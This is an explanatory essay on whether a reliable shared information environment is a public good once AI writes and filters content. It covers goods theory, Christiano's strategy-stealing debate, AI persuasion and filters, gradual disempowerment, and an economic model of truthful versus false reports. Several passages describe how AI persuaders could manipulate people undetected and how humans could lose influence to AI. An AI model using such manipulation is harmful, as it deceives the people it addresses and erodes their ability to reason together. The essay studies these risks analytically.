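# The shared epistemic environment as a non-excludable good under AI-generated content

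## The shared epistemic environment and what kind of good it is

A person's epistemic environment is everything outside their head that shapes what they can come to know: sources, records, search tools, other people's beliefs, and norms about whom to trust. Philosophers took up the idea fairly recently. Their theories of knowledge had long focused more on the individual thinker than on the surroundings that supply evidence. Cardiff University's *An Epistemic Environmentalist Analysis, From Twitter to X* (2025) defines the environment broadly enough to include a classroom's seating plan and the posters on its walls.

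AI systems now write, rank and summarise much of what people find in that environment. Can a household, a firm or a town still protect its own access to reliable information by paying for good sources and software, or does some of what it needs exist only when everyone has it? Economists have a vocabulary for such questions, developed for things like lighthouses and national defence. In their terms, only some parts of the information environment are public goods, although people often apply the label to all of it. The difference matters for what a household, firm or town can buy for itself.

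A hypothetical town draws its water from a well. A laboratory report says the well contains arsenic above the legal limit, but a second document in the same format says the laboratory mishandled its samples. A video appears to show the waterworks manager admitting to a cover-up, and the manager calls it a fake. In a month the town will vote on a treatment plant that would raise everyone's water bill. One household has a perfect AI advisor, which reads everything available to it, judges it without error and works only for that household. No such advisor exists, but assuming one rules out bad advice as the cause of any problem the household still has.

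### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods with two tests. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good" in 1954 by the absence of rivalry, and Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which tells this history, gives rice as an example of a rival good and a streetlight as an example of a non-excludable one, since whoever pays for the light can't stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

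The two tests sort goods into four classes. Private goods, such as food, are rival and excludable. Club goods, such as a film in a cinema or a subscription newspaper, are non-rival, but the owner can turn away people who don't pay. Common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, are rival, but it is hard to keep people from using them. Economists associate this class with Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. Public goods are non-rival and non-excludable. A public bad, such as smog over a city, is a harm with the same two properties.

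*The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2022) explains that, for the Ostroms, excludability and rivalry come in degrees and depend on the technology and institutions of the day. Analogue radio was a public good until digital broadcasting let stations exclude listeners who didn't pay. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves.

Excludability matters because it determines who will pay. Suppose two households would each give up to $100 to learn whether their well is safe, and an independent test costs $150. Together they value the answer at $200, so the test is worth doing. If the laboratory can keep the result from anyone who hasn't paid, each household pays $75 and comes out $25 ahead. If the result will reach both households regardless, a household that pays alone loses $50 while its neighbour gains $100. Each household is then better off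 not paying, whatever the other does. If the neighbour pays, it gains $100 instead of $25, and if the neighbour doesn't, it avoids a $50 loss. So neither pays and the well isn't tested, which economists call the free-rider problem. The payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses a radio station as its example.

### Sorting the parts

| Part of the environment | Does use by one leave less for others? | Can anyone shut out non-payers? | Nearest class |
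|---|---|---|---|
| A single report | No | Yes, until buyers talk | Club good |
| An archive or encyclopedia | The text, no; servers and editors' time, yes | Yes, but open ones choose not to | Public good by policy |
| The community's general knowledge | No | No, for anyone who lives there | Local public good |
| Other people's beliefs | No | No, short of moving away | Local public good or bad |
| Common knowledge | No | Not within the group that has it | Public good inside the group |
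| The general credibility of recordings and documents | Honest use, no; forgery, yes | Mostly no | Common-pool resource |

A single report is the easiest part of the shared epistemic environment to sell. A household, for example, can pay a laboratory to test its tap water for arsenic and keep the result private. But exclusive possession of an idea is hard to keep while using it, as the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) points out. If the family suddenly starts buying bottled water by the crate, the neighbours can guess that something is wrong. News leaks more directly, because readers repeat it to people who never paid. Joseph Stiglitz's *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* calls knowledge an "impure" public good for a similar reason, since trade secrets and patents restrict some of it for some of the time. Although the information itself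 is non-rival, the advantage of having it first is rival. Knowing about the arsenic before the neighbours do is worth a great deal to someone selling a house, but that advantage disappears as others learn.

Archives and encyclopedias belong to the knowledge commons, a stock of shared knowledge that many people add to and anyone may use. The literature is inconsistent about what kind of good this is. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) defines a commons as rival and non-excludable, like a fishery, while *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) describes information as non-rival. The two papers are probably describing different layers of the commons. Reading an encyclopedia article doesn't use it up, but the servers that deliver it have limited capacity. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that automated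 crawlers accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic and that it had difficulty serving human readers during spikes, as recounted in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025). The time of people who check contributions is also limited. Williams argues that every successful knowledge commons has a step at which someone accepts or rejects contributions, such as peer review in academia, and a plausible but wrong submission takes up some of the reviewers' time.

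An open encyclopedia is still excludable, because its keepers could put up a paywall at any time. Noroozian and colleagues worry that access could close gradually, as site owners fed up with AI crawlers restrict material that used to be free to everyone.

General knowledge is knowledge useful to everyone in a community, as opposed to facts about one person's situation. In the town, it includes what arsenic does to the body and which laboratories do careful work. The household can learn all of this from its advisor, but it can't buy the benefit of living among people who also know it. Similarly, a school can turn a pupil away, but nobody can easily keep a resident from sharing in the prosperity of a well-educated population.

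Other people's beliefs reach a household as an externality rather than as something it buys. A neighbour who is wrong about the well affects the household without paying or being paid for that effect, partly by voting on the mistaken belief and partly by influencing what the household believes. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022) argues that people constantly take cues from those around them, so it is hard to go on believing in a crisis while the neighbours look relaxed. Levy regards this as rational, since what others believe is usually evidence, but the same habit spreads error when the cues are bad. Some environments are easier to leave than others. Leaving a town's water supply usually means moving house, whereas many users left the social network X for its rival Bluesky, though Cardiff University's analysis warns that such moves may sort people by politics until no platform remains where they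 meet.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge matters when people will act only if they expect others to act too. A board of directors can have common knowledge that outsiders lack. Within the group, though, a single member can't buy it alone, because it consists of what the other members know about each other.

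The last part is the general credibility of recordings and documents, meaning how far a stranger can trust one on sight. Levy uses the term "epistemic pollution" for features of the environment that make it harder for people to know things, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. The central case is the imitation of expertise. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change" whose reports copied the format of the real panel's. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals, and when this came out, genuine journals lost credibility too. If someone faked the second water document in the town, it is this type of pollution. Synthetic content (text, images, audio or video made wholly or mostly by AI, whether true or false) is not pollution merely because a machine made it. An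 accurate AI summary of the laboratory report would improve the town's epistemic environment.

Credibility seems to fit better with common-pool resources, such as fisheries, than with public goods, where most writers would place it. Honest people can rely on the good reputation of laboratory reports without depleting it, but each forger damages it, and an honest laboratory cannot fully protect its share. A well-known brand or a verifiable signature gives partial protection, provided that readers recognise the brand or check the signature.

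### The AI systems involved

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request. The kind that writes text is a large collection of numbers. During training, a computer feeds it passages from books, websites and forums, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough training, the model can continue almost any passage, which includes following a question with an answer. Developers then train it further on good examples and graded attempts, which makes its answers more useful and, where someone can check them, more accurate. Even then, the model can be wrong, because learning to predict text favors what is likely to appear in text, which is often but not always true. It also can't learn from training about anything that happens afterward, so a model that finished training in June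 has not learned about a water test in September.

Retrieval deals with the second limit. When a user asks about the well, an AI search tool turns the question into search queries, fetches documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them, usually with links. The answer can then be as recent as the documents, but it will also repeat their errors unless the model catches them.

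A personal agent is a model that uses tools and has access to the user's accounts, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It could, for example, request sampling records from the waterworks, subscribe to a trade journal and go through the morning's messages. A personal filter is software that removes, ranks or labels incoming content for one user. An AI advisor is any AI system that a person or group relies on to find, judge and summarise information. In practice, one product may fill more than one of these roles.

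### Two positions

The case for private protection is stronger than people who discuss public goods tend to allow. Clean outdoor air is the textbook public good, but a family in a smoggy city can still buy a good filter and breathe clean air at home. On this view, an advisor does for claims what the filter does for air. Even economists who worry about the whole system include this possibility in their models. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) include a group of consumers who have a free and perfect method of telling truth from lies and who disregard the lies. Misinformation may even help fund protection against it, since the same paper cites field evidence that concern about AI-made misinformation lowers trust in news generally but raises demand for the most trusted outlets.

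Groups can also buy private protection together. A union or a neighbourhood association, for example, can buy an advisor for all its members. Agents might also reduce the free-rider problem by making it easy to collect binding pledges for a well test that goes ahead only if enough households sign. This is speculative, but the two households in the example above fail to cooperate only because they can't commit to each other.

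Shared protection has an awkward record. From 2009 Twitter put a blue check beside accounts whose owners it had verified, including many little-known journalists, and readers learned to use it as a rough guide to whom to believe. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could get the same mark for a subscription fee. Cardiff University's analysis concludes that this left users worse off than if there had never been a check, because they went on trusting a symbol that no longer meant anything. That decision would have affected a household with its own advisor much less. *Epistemic environmentalism* (Ryan, 2018) proposes a public register of "epistemic polluters" for experts and certain institutions that give dishonest testimony. This raises a similar worry, because somebody has to keep the register and the town might not trust them.

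Defenders of shared protection can grant that a household has a perfect advisor and still argue that it depends on how its neighbours vote. The household knows the well is contaminated, but if most of its neighbours believe the second document, the town will reject the treatment plant. The household can drink bottled water at home, but there will still be arsenic in the water at the school. It can try to persuade its neighbours, but to them its advisor's analysis looks like one more confident, well-formatted document in a dispute already full of them. The forgers have been eroding the credibility the household would need to convince them.

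Another objection is that even an advisor with perfect judgement is limited to the available evidence. If nobody has sampled the well since spring, the advisor should answer that nobody knows whether the water is safe today. This objection has less force for facts that are cheap to gather, since a household can commission a test of its own tap. It has a lot of force for a twenty-year record of illness in the district, which no one can buy if no one kept it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect markets to produce too little truthful information because those who gather it collect only part of its value. They add that correcting falsehoods is also a public good, so markets will produce too little of that as well.

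The private side can reply that advisors will get cheap. Once every household has one, the neighbours' beliefs will improve too, and so will the vote, without further intervention. This is a serious reply, and much of the disagreement is about whether protection that works for one household still works when all of them have it. One complication in the town is that whoever is behind the second document can buy AI too.

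## Whether each group can match any persuader with its own AI

If the people behind the second water document buy AI to make their case, the household and its neighbours can buy AI to find its flaws, and the two may cancel out. AI safety researchers have examined this hope most closely when discussing a contest between humans and AI systems for influence over the distant future. Their debate consists of arguments rather than measurements, so we can learn from it what conditions the hope depends on, but not how often they hold.

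### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with those of the people around it, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. He presents an argument that humans would also end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the future. He borrows it from Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the field, who analysed coalitions in unit-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to 1. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1 percent of the resources. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI is, all 100 players are in identical positions, so each can expect 1 percent of the influence and the humans together can expect 99 percent.

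The humans can do this without watching the AI if they act as one team. Whatever strategy the AI picks, even one involving chance, all 99 groups can play the same strategy and hold the AI to 1 percent on average. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a side in a two-sided contest over a fixed total that has a good enough reply to every strategy also has a single plan that does as well against all of them, at least if the number of possible moves is finite. A minority has no such guarantee. When three equal groups decide by majority vote how to divide a fixed total, any two of them can take all of it.

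This only works if human groups can do as well as the AI, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence, a human group of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption's name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in Hex, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

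Copying another AI's strategy works best for gathering resources. If an AI has a plan for making money, a human group's AI can follow the same plan and keep the profits for the group. Copying works less well when the strategy depends on the cause it promotes, since a speech that persuades people to support one cause won't persuade them to support a different one.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how humans could copy a plan that they can't observe or wouldn't understand. Christiano replied that the humans' AI would run the same search as the other AI and find an equally good plan, rather than literally copy one. Dai still saw a tension, because an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, which a rival can exploit.

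Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The fifth and sixth are about persuasion.

### Persuasion as a weak point

The fifth failure is "persuasion as fragility". An aligned AI takes its goals from the people it serves, so an attacker doesn't need to defeat the AI if it can change what those people want. An AI with fixed goals of its own isn't vulnerable in this way. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that they would accept this. He thinks it may be harder to accept than the restrictions needed for physical safety, because people who would happily live behind walls would still want to talk to each other. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who later sorted the eleven failures in a comment, classed this one as a result of humans wanting other things besides influence.

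The sixth failure is "asymmetric persuasion". Even if two sides have equally good AI, one may have an advantage because its conclusions are easier to argue for. Finnveden says in the same discussion that values that are easy to argue for are an advantage whenever other people's support is worth winning. In the town, "your water bill will go up" is easier to get across than a table of arsenic concentrations. If both campaigns use the same AI, both messages improve, and the first may well remain more persuasive. The forgers also have more messages to choose from, because they aren't limited to true claims as an honest campaign is.

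Christiano ends by observing that humans may not need to copy every strategy, because a majority that can't copy what a minority is doing may still be able to stop it. Towns deal with arson by paying for police and fire inspectors, not by burning down the arsonist's house. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but it gives little support to the hope that each household can look after itself, because the majority has to act together to stop a minority.

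### Keeping your share of a shrinking total

If every group matched every persuader, Taylor's argument would guarantee each group its share of influence. But a group could keep its share and still get a bad outcome when the groups' actions also change the total.

In an invented example, ten equal groups each start with 20 units of well-being. A group can pollute the shared information environment, for example by flooding it with forged reports that favour its side. Each act of pollution gives the group responsible 2 units and takes 1 unit from every group, including the one responsible.

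| Groups that pollute | Each polluter ends with | Each other group ends with | Total | Each polluter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 200 | – |
| One | 21 | 19 | 192 | 10.9% |
| All ten | 12 | – | 120 | 10% |

A group that pollutes ends up 1 unit ahead of where it would otherwise have been, whatever the others do. So a group that cares only about its own total will pollute, and a group that wants to protect its share will copy any rival that does. Once all ten pollute, strategy-stealing has kept every group at the 10 percent share it began with, but each has gained 2 units and lost 10, leaving it 8 units worse off than at the start.

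It made sense for Christiano to look at shares, because he treats the total to be shared as roughly fixed. He thinks that what anyone can achieve in the very long run depends mostly on facts such as how many stars are within reach, which present decisions hardly affect unless they cause extinction. The quality of a town's information is not fixed, because it depends mostly on how the groups themselves behave.

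Finnveden pointed out in the comments that Taylor's argument depends on a fixed total, and that small groups can do well out of public goods by letting large groups provide them. In the example, suppose nine of the ten groups form a bloc and count their losses together. An act of pollution by the bloc now gains it 2 units and loses it 9, so the bloc stops. The tenth group still gains a net 1 unit by polluting, so it continues. If the bloc retaliates in kind, it loses 7 units to inflict a loss of 1. Preventing the tenth group's pollution would instead save the bloc 9 units and deprive the polluter of only 1. Both sides could therefore gain from a deal, although paying polluters to stop may encourage others to threaten pollution. Finnveden lists threats to destroy value as a separate reason the fixed-total argument can fail.

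The example assumes that nobody can filter out the pollution. Suppose instead that every group has a filter that blocks 90 percent of the harm, so each act harms each group by 0.1 units. If all ten pollute, each gains 2 units and loses 1, compared with a net loss of 8 without filters. The groups would break even if the filters blocked 80 percent of the harm, and would lose if they blocked less. The filters would presumably also reduce the polluters' gains, in which case fewer groups would pollute.

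### Can a filter recognise manipulation?

Christiano and Dai argued about this in 2021, after Christiano wrote a fictional account of humans gradually losing control to AI. Dai asked why the people in the story didn't go collectively insane first, as nations, parties and individuals aimed AI propaganda at each other. Christiano replied that by the time AI could cause that much trouble, other AI would be keeping most people from seeing such propaganda. Dai asked how people could avoid it without retreating into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs.

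Christiano proposed several layers of defence, beginning with ignoring messages from strangers. Anyone who wanted his attention would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so that attackers would pay even when his defences detected them late. Automated systems would read most messages before he did and report the effect the sender was hoping for.

Christiano thought such systems could keep up with attackers because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. To choose the message, the attacker has to predict that it will make the reader do something for a reason the reader wouldn't endorse. A defender with equally good AI can make the same prediction. This is clearest when an attacker generates many messages and sends the one its model rates most effective. The defender can run an equally good model on that message and get the same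 rating. Christiano compared the problem to computer security. He didn't think it was especially hard in principle, but said it might be too hard for civilisation in practice.

Dai objected that manipulation needn't look like an attack. Someone could tell an AI to chat with Christiano for months, in its owner's name, to maximise the chance that he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends, while keeping the risk of detection low. Each message could pass for ordinary conversation, so the filter might have nothing to flag.

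Dai tried to design a filter that would model what the real Wei Dai might naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI had manipulated him. But people sometimes change their minds in surprising ways. If Dai did and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and could get him blocked. People would end up saying what the filters allowed, and moral and philosophical progress would depend more on the filters' models than on anyone's thinking. A bad model might also be impossible to fix, because a proposed correction would look just like an attack.

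Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind, and that he would rather judge a message by its effects than guess whether its sender was compromised. He distinguished three things: the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, the one they actually reach, and the AI's best guess at the ideal judgement after seeing the actual one. An attacker sends a message to distort the actual judgement, hoping to distort the AI's guess too. Christiano claimed that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect to push the AI's guess in any chosen direction.

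This follows from ordinary probability theory, as an example from the town shows. Suppose an advisor is 60 percent confident that its user would, on careful reflection, favour the treatment plant, and the user's stated opinion normally matches the reflective one 80 percent of the time. The advisor's confidence falls to about 27 percent if the user says no and rises to about 86 percent if the user says yes. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average 60 percent, so someone who knows only what the advisor knows can't expect to move its confidence either way. A forger then sends the user a message that makes practically anyone say no. An advisor unaware of the message drops to 27 percent, as the forger intended, but one that knows the message's effect learns nothing from the "no" and stays at 60 percent.

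The private side can fairly claim this result, but it protects only the advisor's estimate. In Christiano's scenario the AI does much of the acting, so the outcome depends largely on its estimate. In the town, the user votes after reading and believing the forgery. The advisor can explain the error, as Christiano suggests it should, but the explanation helps only if the user listens.

The result also depends on the advisor knowing what the attacker knows, and Christiano himself pointed out that the attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. The forgers might know that they have already fooled the three neighbours whose opinion the household most respects. An advisor without this information would count the neighbours' agreement as three separate pieces of evidence against the plant, even though all three were fooled by the same forgery.

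Dai then described the attack he was most worried about, in which an AI imitates a normal conversation about what one ought to do but chooses every line to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. Any errors would be philosophical ones that neither the listener nor the listener's AI knew how to detect. In Christiano's simple model of this, the attacker drafts several things a sincere person might say and sends the one that most helps its side. A defender of equal skill can tell that each message favours that side, and after enough messages it should notice that the errors all favour the same side.

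But Christiano also saw the gap in this defence, which is that the defender hasn't seen the drafts the attacker threw away. Suppose that half of what a sincere person might say about the laboratory would favour the forgers' side. An attacker that writes eight drafts and picks the best will have a favourable one to send 255 times in 256. Ten favourable messages in a row would then look suspicious, because a sincere person would produce such a run only about once in a thousand conversations. If the laboratory really was careless, though, nine in ten sincere remarks might favour that side, and a sincere person would produce the same run about a third of the time. To tell an attacker from a sincere person, the defender has to know how strong the honest case is, which is what the household was trying to find out by talking to people.

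Christiano thought this could happen only where the right answer depends on things that other people know and you and your AI don't, or where you want to leave the answer to a process that involves other people. He treated these cases as a side issue because he imagined events moving so fast that people could put off their hard moral questions until things calmed down, although he worried that they might instead keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere. Such cases are normal in a shared epistemic environment. The household depends on other people for the sampling records and for news of who has fallen ill, and the town votes in a month, so the question can't be put off for long.

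An attacker whose AI is no better than the defender's can therefore still have an advantage if the attacker knows more about the neighbours or can choose among drafts that the defender never sees. This advantage is largest where people have to work out the answer together. Christiano's argument seems basically right for claims that are easy to check, such as those about one's own tap water, and there a household with a good advisor may need little help from anyone else.

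### The price of a closed bubble

A household that can't tell honest talk from optimised talk can refuse to listen to either. This protects it from the forgers, but the household also can't learn from the neighbour who has just had a sample tested, and it gives up any chance of changing the neighbours' minds before the vote. The neighbours, in turn, can no longer learn from the household.

Finnveden expects people to let AI assistants choose much of what they read. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he writes that this could be crucial for resisting persuasion but also dangerous. Some people may ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and if one of those views is correct, they may never find out. Communities could also press their members to adopt such filters, and the assistants would then enforce the group's opinions, even though each member supposedly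 controls their own assistant.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, described in 2021 how this might spread. People who fear that someone else's AI will manipulate them or their children have a reason to allow only material that fits what they already believe. At the extreme, society splits into isolated ideological groups that can hardly cooperate. Barnes thought the overall threat from AI persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard failures of AI alignment, and gave a reason for calm: evolution should have made people hard to sway in short encounters with those they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners have more influence, but they have only so many hours in a day. AI companions and assistants remove that limit. (How much AI actually shifts opinions is a matter for experiments.)

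Barnes also identified a problem with parity that arises during training. A developer can train an AI to persuade by asking people whether they found it convincing, but training one to explain things correctly requires experts who can check its explanations. Persuaders may therefore improve faster than advisors, even when both start from the same model.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden uses "asymmetric persuasion" to mean that AI is better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods, which he wants to bring about. Christiano uses the same phrase for a failure in which some conclusions are easier to sell, whether or not they are true. Finnveden's proposals include independent evaluators who publish reports on how truthful AIs are, and laws against paying developers to make their AIs speak well of the payer. A household could benefit from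 these measures but couldn't set them up on its own. The tools themselves may be easier to get, since Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong ones quickly. Presumably the same is true of persuaders, and matching them could get expensive if false claims cost less to make than to check.

### When culture no longer needs accurate people

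*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a threat that, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't depend on anyone wanting to mislead. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over society as machines become more competitive at nearly everything people do, including making art and keeping each other company. This could happen even if no AI seeks power.

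Tom Davidson disagrees with much of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he accepts its argument that cultures have until now had to keep people economically productive, and so alive. A belief system that left its followers unable to farm or trade would not last long. If AI does the work, this constraint disappears. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, warned in an interview with Rob Wiblin that culture could then drift in ways that are bad for humans, and that competition could cause this even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned.

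Finnveden makes a similar point about beliefs. In the past, groups that wanted influence needed a fairly accurate picture of the world. A group that hands its decisions to a capable AI can keep its influence while its members' beliefs become less accurate. He isn't sure how much this pressure towards accuracy has mattered historically, but finds it hard to rule out that it mattered a lot. If it did, strategy-stealing could succeed in preserving every group's share of influence while the people in all of them understood less and less.

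One reply is that humans will own the AIs and have the money, so AI-made culture will have to please them. But culture also shapes what pleases people. Another reply, from the online debate over the paper, is that there may be a limit to how engaging content can get. If AI makes it cheap to get close to that limit, a side that pays for 1 percent of the content might compete on nearly equal terms with a side that pays for the other 99 percent. This is a decent argument for parity, especially for small groups, but it doesn't apply to a group whose message is less appealing.

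Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, given how selfish and closed-minded people can be, and that people have time to respond to a problem that develops gradually. The extra time helps less with beliefs than with most other problems, because people need good judgement to notice that their judgement is getting worse. For this reason, Finnveden worries that a sufficiently bad epistemic environment might not correct itself.

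The most hopeful reply is that wise, aligned AI advisors would warn their users. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests that advisors who reason well might recognise runaway AI self-improvement as dangerous and advise against it. An advisor could also tell its user that a filter has become too strict, or that a favourite source is becoming less reliable. Leaders have often ignored good advice or picked advisors who flatter them, but inexpensive, honest advice should still prevent many mistakes.

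Giving each group an honest AI advisor would not be enough in the example of the ten groups, where nobody is making a mistake. Each advisor would tell its group that they will all be 8 units worse off if everyone pollutes, but also that the group itself will be 1 unit better off if it pollutes, whatever the others do. The advisors could help the groups negotiate a ban and check that everyone keeps to it, much as Finnveden hopes AI will help to design treaties and monitoring systems. The groups would still have to agree to the ban, and it would protect each of them only as long as the others kept to it.

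## A model of truthful and false information in one market

In the example of the ten groups, polluting always benefited the polluter. In a real market, the profit from a false report depends on how many people believe it. If enough readers have good advisors, lying might become unprofitable, and nobody would need to negotiate a ban. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's 2025 model of the information market allows for this possibility. In the model, AI can also take income away from people who gather true information, even if no one is lying.

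### How the market works

The producers in the model are newspapers, websites and anyone else who publishes to attract visits. Each decides how many true and how many false reports to make. Readers pay nothing, and producers earn their money from advertisers.

New reports add to two stocks, one of true information ($Q_T$) and one of false ($Q_L$). Both stocks also shrink, because the world changes and old reports stop being useful:

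$$\frac{dQ_T}{dt} = T - \delta Q_T, \qquad \frac{dQ_L}{dt} = L - \delta Q_L$$

Here $T$ and $L$ are the amounts of new true and false information per period, and $\delta$ is the fraction of each stock that goes out of date.

A share $\omega$ of readers, like the household with the perfect advisor, can screen out every lie at no cost. The other readers can't tell true reports from false ones. A reader who can screen spends $v_I T^{\sigma}$ minutes on new reports, and one who can't spends $v_U (T+L)^{\sigma}$, where $v_I$ and $v_U$ measure how much each kind of reader values new information. The exponent $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, so reading time grows more slowly than the supply of reports. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, doubling the number of reports increases reading time by about 41 percent. Each producer's share of this time is proportional to how much it has published, except that readers who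 can screen spend no time on lies.

AI tools and platforms take a share $\lambda$ (lambda) of all reading time, and producers earn only from the rest. A producer that makes $t$ true and $l$ false reports therefore earns

$$(1-\lambda)\left[\omega v_I T^{\sigma-1}\, t + (1-\omega)\, v_U (T+L)^{\sigma-1}(t+l)\right]$$

and spends

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\,(t+\theta l)^{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term in the brackets is attention from readers who can screen, which only true reports attract. The second is attention from all other readers, which any report attracts. The parameter $\theta$ (theta) is the cost of a lie relative to that of a true report, and lies between 0 and 1. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, so each additional report costs more than the one before, and $c$ sets the general level of costs.

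### When lying stops paying

Suppose a lie costs half as much as a true report, so the budget for one true report buys two lies. If 60 out of 100 readers can screen out lies, the true report can attract all 100, while each lie can attract only the other 40, for a total of 80, so telling the truth pays better. If only 40 readers can screen out lies, each lie can attract the other 60, for a total of 120, and lying pays better.

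Proposition 1 in the paper is the general version. Producers make no false reports at all if

$$\frac{\omega v_I}{(1-\omega)\, v_U}\cdot\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} > 1.$$

If both kinds of reader value information equally, $v_I$ and $v_U$ cancel out and the condition becomes $\omega > 1-\theta$. More than 50 percent of readers must then be able to screen if lies cost half as much as truth, and more than 80 percent if lies cost a fifth as much.

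Once enough households have bought advisors to protect themselves, the market stops producing false information, which also protects households without advisors, much like herd immunity. As with vaccines, though, households may buy too few advisors because they don't benefit from the protection they give others.

If too few readers can screen, true and false reports exist side by side. Proposition 2 gives the share of new reports that are false:

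$$P = 1-\left[\frac{\omega v_I}{(1-\omega)\, v_U}\cdot\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The share settles at this level because truth earns more as it becomes scarce. When most reports are lies, readers who can screen have little to read, so each true report gets a lot of their time and some producers go back to telling the truth. When lies are scarce, the opposite happens. With equal values and $\sigma$ at 0.5, the formula gives these shares:

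| Readers who can screen | False share if a lie costs half as much as truth | False share if a lie costs a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 99% |
| 40% | 56% | 97% |
| 50% | 0% | 94% |
| 60% | 0% | 86% |
| 70% | 0% | 66% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

With cheap lies, half of all readers can be infallible and 94 percent of new reports will still be false.

Readers who can screen out lies also lose when fewer other readers can. If lies cost half as much to produce as true reports and $\varepsilon$ is 2, a drop in the share of readers who can screen from 50 to 40 percent reduces the supply of true reports by about 38 percent, because producers shift part of their effort to lies. Even a household that filters out every lie then has fewer true reports to read.

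Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe a "drone war" over $\omega$, in which AI helps some people detect lies and others disguise them. They suspect that the disguisers are ahead, but call the question open. They are more confident that AI lowers $\theta$ by making lies easier to produce. In Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz placed today's society in the mixed outcome, with a lot of good information and a lot of garbage. Ventura-Bolet said in the same interview that checking would always be harder than misleading, unless each person had an unbiased agent that read everything alongside them, which is close to what the private side hopes for.

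The relative cost of lies, $\theta$, could also rise if AI reduced the cost of true reports faster than the cost of false ones. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) say in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* that people are still better than AI at investigative research, but that this lead may narrow.

### A filter cannot supply missing reports

Now suppose that nobody lies. With equal values, producers make this much true information per period:

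$$T = \left[(1-\lambda)\,\frac{v}{c}\right]^{\frac{1}{\varepsilon-\sigma}}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, and the share of reading time taken by AI tools rises from zero to half. The exponent is then two thirds, so output falls to $0.5^{2/3} \approx 0.63$ of its original level, a drop of about 37 percent. It falls by less than half because producers drop their most expensive reports first and because each remaining report gets more attention. Even a perfect filter would not help, because there are no false reports to remove and the household is missing reports that nobody had a reason to write.

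Sites could plausibly lose visits on this scale. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to outside sites by about 40 percent.

The calculation above treats the value and cost of information as fixed, but in the longer run both depend on the stock of true information. When the stock is very small, reporters have little to build on and new reports cost too much to produce. When it is very large, little is left worth finding out. The ratio of value to cost is therefore highest somewhere in between, and the market can end up with either a substantial stock or none.

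With the numbers Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their figures, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the healthy stock by about 19 percent. Once $\lambda$ passes roughly 0.5, the healthy outcome no longer exists and the stock shrinks to zero. These numbers are illustrative, so 0.5 is not a forecast, but any curve of the same shape has a threshold beyond which the stock collapses. For the same reason, a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. If the stock falls low enough, it keeps falling after the shock has passed.

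The household's advisor may add to the problem. If it reads the local paper and reports back, nobody in the house sees an advertisement, and that reading time counts towards $\lambda$. If everyone in town gets such an advisor, $\omega$ reaches 100 percent and nobody forges a laboratory report, but $\lambda$ also approaches 100 percent and no reporter calls the laboratory. Making advisors cheap enough for everyone would therefore stop the forgeries, but it would also stop the true reporting unless the advisors paid for what they read.

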